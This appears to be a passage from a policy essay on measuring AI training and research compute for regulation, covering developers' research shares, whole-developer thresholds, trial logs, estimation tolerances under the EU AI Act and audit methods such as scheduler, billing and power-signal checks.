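Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is based on financial documents that journalists saw, which included projections for the last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings research compute to $2 billion and the total to $5 billion. A three-year period would raise the total to $6 billion and lower the final runs' share from 9.6% to about 8%.

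The cost of the final runs is uncertain too. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The lowest values give a cost of $130 million, and the highest give $1.2 billion. Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of $5 billion, so the conclusion that most of the money went elsewhere seems to hold.

The estimate for MiniMax depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the final runs' share from 22.6% to 12.2%, but the lower figure is a lower bound because the research total still includes work on those models.

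Open projects provide direct measurements of how much compute goes to development. Morrison and colleagues report that development took 82.2% of Olmo 3's GPU-hours, up from about 50% in an earlier study of Olmo models, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025).

| Developer or project | Unit | Share outside final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Spending | 90.4% |
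| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | Spending | 87.7% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | Spending | 77.4% |
| Earlier Olmo models | Project compute | about 50% |
| Olmo 3 | GPU-hours | 82.2% |

These shares are only roughly comparable. The company figures include synthetic data and unreleased models. The Olmo 3 figure leaves out 4.9 million GPU-hours of data generation, which ran on different chips. Shares of FLOP would also differ from shares of spending. If OpenAI's research reached half the utilisation of its final runs, those runs would account for 17.5% of the FLOP but 9.6% of the spending.

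Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise from 50% to 82% to the growing number of training stages, each with its own experiments. This explains only part of the rise, because development took 68.5% of the compute even in Olmo 3's pre-training stage, and more than 91% in the later stages. Morrison and colleagues also suggest that automated research could increase development's share further, but they have no measurements of this.

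DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives a training cost of about $5.6 million, which covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The report states these exclusions, but many readers took the widely quoted figure for the cost of developing the model.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That figure isn't limited to research or broken down by use, so it doesn't show whether the final runs' share has changed.

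Even a complete count of one developer's research would leave out much of the research its models rely on. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. DeepSeek developed only five of the 17 innovations listed for its model, and Barnett thinks even this overstates its share, because developers tend to cite their own work.

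Many of these innovations took little compute. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/250,000 of the EU threshold. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations because they only made the same calculations run faster. Among the others, compute per innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and earlier work, so the researchers used more compute than the figures show.

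### Arguments about whole-developer counts

The best argument for counting a developer's whole research compute is that labels don't affect the result, as with a whole-project count. The developer also gains nothing by releasing a small model first or passing on knowledge through data instead of weights. The count can also include companies with small final runs. If a company's final runs take 5 × 10^24 FLOP and make up a tenth of its research compute, a model threshold of 10^25 FLOP misses it, but its whole-developer total is 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

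A developer's total compute may also be easier to estimate from outside than the compute used for a particular model, because finding out which operations went into a model requires internal records. Epoch AI, for example, estimated how much compute OpenAI has from the data-centre power capacity the company disclosed. However, an outside estimate includes the chips that serve customers. The same chips may also be used for research on the same day, so separating the two uses requires internal records too.

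The main objection to whole-developer counts is that a developer's total is a poor guide to any one of its models. A company that trains 50 small models with 10^24 FLOP each uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP, while a company that trains one large model may use 2 × 10^25. The second company has the lower total but probably the more capable model. Duties such as testing for dangerous capabilities make sense only for a particular model.

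A whole-developer count also favours companies that follow others. Denain and Wu argue that a competitor who learns what works at the leading companies could reproduce their results for a fraction of the original cost. The follower could then have a much lower total for an equally capable model. Their evidence is weak, since MiniMax's higher share of final runs fits this pattern but Z.ai's share does not. The argument is still plausible, and Barnett's finding that DeepSeek took most of the listed innovations from elsewhere supports it.

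A developer could also keep experiments out of its compute count by moving them to a subsidiary, a university partner or a contractor. SB 53's revenue test addresses a similar problem by including affiliates, but a contractor may not be an affiliate. A compute rule would need to cover research that others carry out for the developer.

The AI Act's threshold applies to the compute used to train a model, so a whole-developer threshold would probably need new legislation in the EU. Such a threshold would suit duties that concern the company, such as reporting how people oversee automated research, and it could serve as the separate trigger those reports need. Duties that concern a model should still depend on that model's own compute and capabilities.

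### Effects on estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Forecasters also need to know how much compute is used outside final runs. They measure gains in algorithmic efficiency by how much the compute needed to reach a given capability falls as methods improve. Barnett cites an estimate that it falls by a factor of about three each year. If developers use more search to make final runs smaller, a data series that counts only those runs will overstate the gain in efficiency.

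Suppose two models are equally capable, but the developer of the later one used more compute for search and less for training. The amounts are in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| | Earlier model | Later model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | 10 | 3.33 | 3 times |
| Search | 1 | 3 | |
| Total | 11 | 6.33 | 1.7 times |

The final runs suggest that methods became three times as efficient, but the compute for the whole project fell by a factor of only 1.7. In general,

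total gain = gain in final runs × (1 + s_old) ÷ (1 + s_new)

where s is search compute divided by final-run compute. If this ratio stays the same, it cancels out, and a series built on final runs gives the right rate of progress even though it leaves out most of the compute. The error comes from a change in the ratio.

The two Olmo studies imply that development compute rose from about 1 to 4.6 times the compute of the final runs. If the same change happened between two equally capable models, and the newer model needed only a third of the compute for its final runs, its total compute would be only about 7% lower. This is only an illustration, because the Olmo models were not equally capable and the newer study counts GPU-hours, not operations.

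Whether to include the search depends on what the forecast is for. A company that already knows the recipe needs only the final run, so the threefold gain is the right figure for forecasting how soon others could copy the model. A forecast of the compute needed to develop the model in the first place has to include the search, and can reasonably divide the search compute among the models that use it.

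GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a series that counts only final training runs would show a gain in efficiency, however much compute OpenAI used for experiments between the two. Epoch AI thinks the growing supply of compute could soon make training runs larger again, in which case the dip would be weak evidence about the long-term trend.

Final training runs may not keep shrinking as a share of research compute. AI 2027 forecasts that a leading company will use 20% of its compute for synthetic data and 5–10% for running its AI researchers, in addition to experiments and training runs. Training would then make up roughly a quarter of research compute, more than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. However, the categories differ, and AI 2027's training runs may include models that the company never releases, so comparing the two figures doesn't establish a rise.

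Forecasters who expect efficiency to keep improving threefold each year should also consider the growth in research compute that has supported that rate. The compute behind each innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett calculates that the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028 if the trend continued. If developers can't increase their research compute that quickly, efficiency may improve more slowly, unless AI systems learn to find good recipes with fewer or smaller trials.

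## Records and checks that would support the count

Anyone who knows a final run's model size and token count can calculate its compute years later, but the compute used by thousands of discarded trials can't be calculated unless the developer logged them at the time. Any count that goes beyond the released weights therefore depends on records kept from the start of the search.

### A sample report

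In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose requiring developers to produce an itemised report that an auditor can check, with a justification for each estimate and exemption. They borrow the idea from financial accounting and leave the report's format to regulators and standards bodies. The table shows one possible format for the developer in the earlier ledger. It assumes that engineers proposed 500 of the small trials and that only engineers used those results.

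| Item | Basis of the figure | FLOP | Uncertainty | Treatment claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | 100 billion parameters, 13 trillion tokens | 7.8 × 10^24 | 10% | Counted |
| Three retraining rounds | Same model, 0.5 trillion tokens each | 9 × 10^23 | 10% | Counted |
| 3,500 small trials used by the agent | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens on average | 4.2 × 10^23 | 30% | Counted |
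| 500 small trials used only by engineers | As above | 6 × 10^22 | 30% | Exempt: lessons learnt by humans |
| 40 mid-size trials | 8 billion parameters, about 160 billion tokens each | 3.1 × 10^23 | 20% | Counted |
| Abandoned run | 100 billion parameters, 3.9 trillion tokens | 2.34 × 10^24 | 10% | Exempt: engineers found a fault and restarted with new weights |
| Inference of the proposing system | 40 billion tokens, assumed 100 billion active parameters | 8 × 10^21 | Factor of 5 | Counted |

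The developer counts 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP and claims exemptions for another 2.4 × 10^24. Listing the exemptions separately lets a regulator see that the abandoned run determines whether the total exceeds the EU threshold, which a single total of 9.4 × 10^24 would not show. Rejecting the exemption for that run would raise the total to 1.18 × 10^25, above the threshold, while rejecting the one for the 500 trials would add only 6 × 10^22.

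Casper and colleagues would allow different exemptions. They would count the abandoned run but leave out open models and data that the developer got for free from others, and work done only to reduce risks to society. They suggest that regulators might still count anything the developer itself released openly in, say, the six months before the project began. Otherwise the developer could publish a half-finished model, continue training it, and leave out the earlier compute by treating the model as a free resource. Each exemption would need its own line, with an amount and a reason.

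The uncertainty is largest for inference because a developer that rents its proposing system may not know the system's size. Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate based on context and the market price of compute. In this case, if the estimate were five times too low, inference would use 4 × 10^22 FLOP, still only 0.3% of all the compute. The report should also give the amount the developer paid, which is known exactly from the invoice.

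Erben and colleagues list the records a provider should keep for verification: the chips used in each training phase, their utilisation, the estimation method, the duration, and the model's architecture. These records are enough to support the lines for large runs, but they don't show who proposed a trial or who used its result. The developer would need that information for the line on the 500 exempt trials.

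### What to log for each trial

The next table shows an invented record for one small trial.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Search and trial number | Search 14, trial 2317 | Lets readers count a shared search once |
| Proposed by | Agent, with its model version | Links the trial to inference compute |
| Parent run | Trial 2290, recipe only | Shows whether the trial inherited weights |
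| Work done | 1 billion parameters, 12 billion of 30 billion planned tokens | Gives the number of operations |
| Hardware time | 8 GPUs of a named type for 6.3 hours, 16-bit format | Allows a second estimate |
| Outcome | Stopped early on a poor forecast | Separates scored candidates from failures |
| Result used by | Agent, for trials 2318 to 2325 | Supports or defeats the exemption for human lessons |
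| Adopted by | Nobody | Shows which trials shaped the recipe |

This trial took 7.2 × 10^19 FLOP by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule. The hardware time implies a utilisation of about 40% on a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so the two sets of figures agree. If the log gave only the planned number of tokens, the estimate would be 2.5 times too high.

The log needs separate fields for use and adoption because an agent can learn from a trial that nobody adopts. Under the literal reading, the Commission's exemption depends on use, not adoption.

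Software can fill in most of the fields. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, can record the hardware time, and the search program can record the parent run and the outcome. Ning and colleagues' system already kept a log of this kind. Human use is harder to record because an engineer may read a chart of 200 trials and remember two of them. A developer could log which results each person opened before making a decision, though that wouldn't show what they learnt. The software should write each entry when the event happens, because a developer that fills in the human-use field after the total nears a threshold has an incentive to do so in its own favour.

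### How estimates go wrong

Erben and colleagues compared hardware-based and parameter-based estimates in 23 cases where developers had published enough detail. The two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. These were whole models with fairly good documentation, so the gap could well be larger for a search made up of thousands of dissimilar jobs.

The study proposes that developers report both estimates and use their geometric mean (the square root of their product). In the ledger, the parameter-based estimate for the released weights is 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the hardware estimate were 1.4 times as high, it would be 1.22 × 10^25, and the geometric mean would be 1.03 × 10^25. The averaging method would then put the model above the EU threshold even with no trials counted. The study's annex instead recommends the harmonic mean, which would be 1.015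 × 10^25, also just above the threshold.

Erben and colleagues put the usual range of utilisation for language models at 20–60%. Small trials often have lower utilisation than a carefully tuned final run. Suppose the developer applies the final run's 40% to all of its GPU-hours, but the 4,000 small trials reached only 20%. Its estimate for the trials would be 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the correct figure of 4.8 × 10^23. That is a serious error in the account of the search, but it adds only 4% to the ledger's total.

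Independent errors largely cancel out over many trials. If each estimate is off by a random 50%, the error in the sum of 4,000 equal trials is

50% ÷ √4,000 ≈ 0.8%

A mistake that affects every trial, such as a wrong utilisation figure, doesn't average out across trials. Measuring utilisation carefully on a few trials of each size is therefore better than refining every record a little.

When trials stop early, multiplying the number of trials by their planned length counts training that never happened. In Jain and colleagues' search, this would overstate the training compute by about half.

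Current tools can't separately measure the utilisation of two processes on one GPU, according to Erben and colleagues. A developer that runs several small trials on one chip, or runs the proposing system beside them, therefore can't reliably divide the measured utilisation between the processes. If the processes use different number formats, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smallest format, which can double the estimate for a 16-bit trial that shares its chip with 8-bit inference. The developer can avoid this problem by counting tokens instead of measuring utilisation.

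**Work that the formula misses.** The 6 × parameters × tokens rule leaves out the part of the attention mechanism that compares tokens with each other. In a standard transformer, this adds roughly

context length ÷ (12 × model width)

to the formula's result, where the context length is the number of tokens the model reads at once and the width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The addition is small for large models. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare a simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. But a small trial model with a width of 512 and a context of 8,192 tokens needs an extra 133%, so the formula misses more than half of its operations.

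Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), the formula is suitable when a transformer's number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the context length. This test looks too weak, because almost any model passes it, including the one in this example. Comparing the context length with the width would work better. The formula can also overestimate compute for small models, as it did for autoresearch's starting program. The developer can get the correct figure per token by running a profiler, which counts the operations in each part of a network, once for each design, and can then multiply that figure by the number of tokens processed.

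### Three tolerances

The main proposals allow for 5%, 20% and 30%, but these percentages apply to different things.

| Tolerance | Proposed or set by | What it allows | Amount on a total of 1.18 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Frontier Model Forum | Simplifications in the calculation | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| 20% | Erben and colleagues | Techniques without detailed tracking | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| 30% | European Commission | Error in the provider's best estimate | 3.6 × 10^24 |

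The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* gives examples of simplifications, such as ignoring the operations that rescale values between layers. The simple formula for Llama 3.1 405B would fail its 5% limit. A developer of small models with long contexts would need the detailed calculation every time.

The 20% rule has the largest effect on a search. Erben and colleagues exclude discarded trials, but a regulator could count trials and still adopt their 20% allowance. In the ledger, the trials and the proposing system's inference together took 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Without the abandoned run, that is about 8% of the total, so the developer could leave the whole search untracked. It could also leave out the retraining rounds, which would bring the untracked share to 18%. With the abandoned run, search compute rises to about 26% of the total, which exceeds the allowance. The abandoned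 run alone is just under 20%, so the developer could omit either that run or the trials, but not both.

To certify that the untracked work is below 20%, the developer needs at least a rough figure for it. It would still have to record the GPU-hours used by the search, but not each trial. Without trial records, it couldn't tell the authority who had used the results.

The Commission measures its 30% margin against the reported figure. Suppose two methods give 1.0 and 1.4, and the provider doesn't know which is right. Reporting 1.0 when the true figure is 1.4 is a 40% error, which is outside the margin, while reporting 1.4 when the true figure is 1.0 is a 29% error, which is within it. The geometric mean is at most 18% off. A provider with two conflicting estimates therefore has a reason to report the mean or the higher figure, although no authority appears to have addressed this.

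The EU threshold lies within the 30% margin of any reported total between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP. The sample report's 9.4 × 10^24 is in this range, so a regulator would have to look at the stated assumptions to judge whether the model is above the threshold.

### What each check can establish

Comparing the developer's own estimates is the check that takes the least work. Erben and colleagues would treat an unexplained mismatch of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so this check would not reveal that the developer had left out an abandoned run that made up a fifth of the total. A regulator could add an estimate based on energy use, but all of these numbers still come from the developer, who could make them agree.

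Scheduler records can show that a job ran, on which chips and for how long. An auditor can compare them with the trial log to find jobs missing from the log. At 40% utilisation on the chip in the earlier example, the abandoned run took about 1.6 million GPU-hours, which would be hard to overlook. The developer controls its own scheduler, but a cloud company's billing records come from a separate party unless the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group.

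Billing records give an upper limit on training compute and can suggest a large run, for example when a customer rents tens of thousands of connected chips for weeks. They don't show which model a job trained or who used the result. It is also unclear whether the EU AI Act gives regulators access to these records, and about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that developers voluntarily request the records from their cloud companies and submit them as proof.

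**Cluster capacity.** Suppose a developer has 10,000 of these chips for 60 days. At 40% utilisation they can perform 2.05 × 10^25 FLOP. The ledger accounts for 1.18 × 10^25, which leaves 8.7 × 10^24, about as much as the final run and the retraining rounds together. That compute may have served customers, trained another model or gone unused, and the capacity figure can't show which. The check is much better for ruling out a large total. With 3,000 chips over the same period, even 60% utilisation gives only 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so a developer with no other hardware could not have passed the EU threshold in those 60 days.

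Regulators first need to know which clusters exist. A US executive order from 2023, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a peak above 10^20 FLOP per second, or roughly 100,000 chips of this type. Training on a cluster a tenth of that size could still exceed the EU threshold in about a month at 40% utilisation.

**Telling training from inference.** A developer might declare inference for customers and run undeclared trials on the same chips. Researchers have had some success telling the two apart from outside. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier that learns from more than 1,400 records of hardware signals. The records cover 93 training workloads, 59 of which the researchers disguised. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports that a classifier identified training from the electric current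 a GPU draws with 97% accuracy, on model families it had not seen.

A classifier that is 97% accurate still produces many false alarms when most jobs are inference. If 1,000 of 10,000 jobs are training and the classifier is equally accurate on both kinds, it flags 970 training jobs and 270 others, so about one flag in five is wrong. The supply-current study also examines a stricter approach, in which an inspector records the signals of permitted work in advance and later looks for departures from them. One evasion it considers is running training on spare capacity alongside declared inference, which small trials could do easily.

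*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that three detection rules each misclassified five non-training loads as training in at least 97% of power traces. These loads included ordinary inference with requests arriving at regular intervals, and a decoy that ran the full weight update and discarded the result. Two of the rules detected asynchronous training, where the chips don't all update in step, in only 59% and 47% of traces. A power signal can therefore give an inspector a reason to ask questions, but it can't prove that the job produced a model, let alone that a released model benefited from it.

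Number formats are also little help in telling training from inference, because developers have trained large models in low-precision formats once associated with inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers the difference in formats too unreliable. It suggests watching for changes to the weights in memory, and estimates that such a method could be ready in less than three years.

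A search is easier to split between distant data centres than a final run, because most trials don't need to communicate while they run, whereas the chips in a final run exchange updates constantly. Each small trial in the ledger takes about 84 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation, or half a day on a machine with eight GPUs. If the developer spread the 4,000 trials evenly over five cloud companies, each company would run 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the EU threshold, in jobs that look like any small customer's. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore assumes that customers who appear unrelated may all be working for one actor.

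Cloud companies could identify the people behind each account, as banks do to prevent money laundering, and a regulator could then add up the jobs. This works only if all the companies take part and the threshold for identifying customers is low enough to include those of this size. A threshold meant to catch large training runs would miss these customers. The check would also have to cover companies in other countries and contractors who run trials under their own names.

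Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This would also flag honest developers whose automated searches worked well. A developer with a good trial log could show which changes produced the result. Without a log, a regulator could not tell whether the performance came from a better training recipe or an undeclared run.

Employees may be the only practical check on who actually read the results. A researcher would know if managers approved an agent's changes without looking at them, and EU whistleblower protections cover reports of breaches of the AI Act. But a regulator can't get such reports on demand, and the absence of one is only weak evidence that managers reviewed the changes.

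### Burden and secrecy

Industry groups object that detailed tracking would take too much work. The Frontier Model Forum says assessing and reporting on every variant of a model is "extremely expensive", and recommends reporting only the best variant in a period such as six months. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asks the EU to drop synthetic data from the count. It argues that only part of a generated dataset ends up in the final training mix, and that isolating the compute for that part is "technically infeasible".

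The Commission kept private synthetic data in the count. Discarded samples count too, so a provider needs only the total compute for the generation job, not the share behind each surviving sample. The same is true of trials, if they count. Compute is harder to attribute for data that a company generated for several purposes, such as text from an existing product, because no single job is clearly connected to the model.

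According to the submission, compute is "readily trackable" because providers must already track it to work out energy use. CSET reports that many large companies have built systems to log compute by project, and that the big cloud companies give customers tools to do the same. In an AI-run search, the program that starts each trial can also write its record, so adding a few fields to 4,000 automatic entries should take little work compared with running the trials.

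Smaller developers have a better case than large ones for an exemption from record-keeping. CSET notes that there is no accepted standard for compute accounting, so each company has to invent its own, and even divisions of one company may keep different records. Shared tools and a standard format would help smaller developers more than an exemption, which would leave them without records if they later approached a threshold. Estimates should be enough for small items, and only runs that could change the result should need detailed accounting.

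Secrecy is the more serious objection. The industry submission says that even the amount of training compute "could be highly sensitive information". Erben and colleagues agree that developers may want to protect architectures and dataset sizes, and they favour hardware estimates partly because these reveal less. A complete trial log is even more sensitive, because a competitor that obtained it could skip the search.

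The developer doesn't have to hand over the log, however. It could submit the itemised report in confidence and keep the log for inspection, much as a company keeps its receipts. The Commission can already request documents from providers under Article 91 of the AI Act. An auditor could check each large run and draw a random sample of the trials. If 10% of the records were false in a way that the auditor could recognise, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them with a probability of

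1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 99.5%

If only 1% were false, the probability would be about 39%, but errors on that scale would hardly affect the total. Sampling can't find trials that the developer never logged, so the auditor would also have to check the scheduler or billing records for jobs missing from the log.
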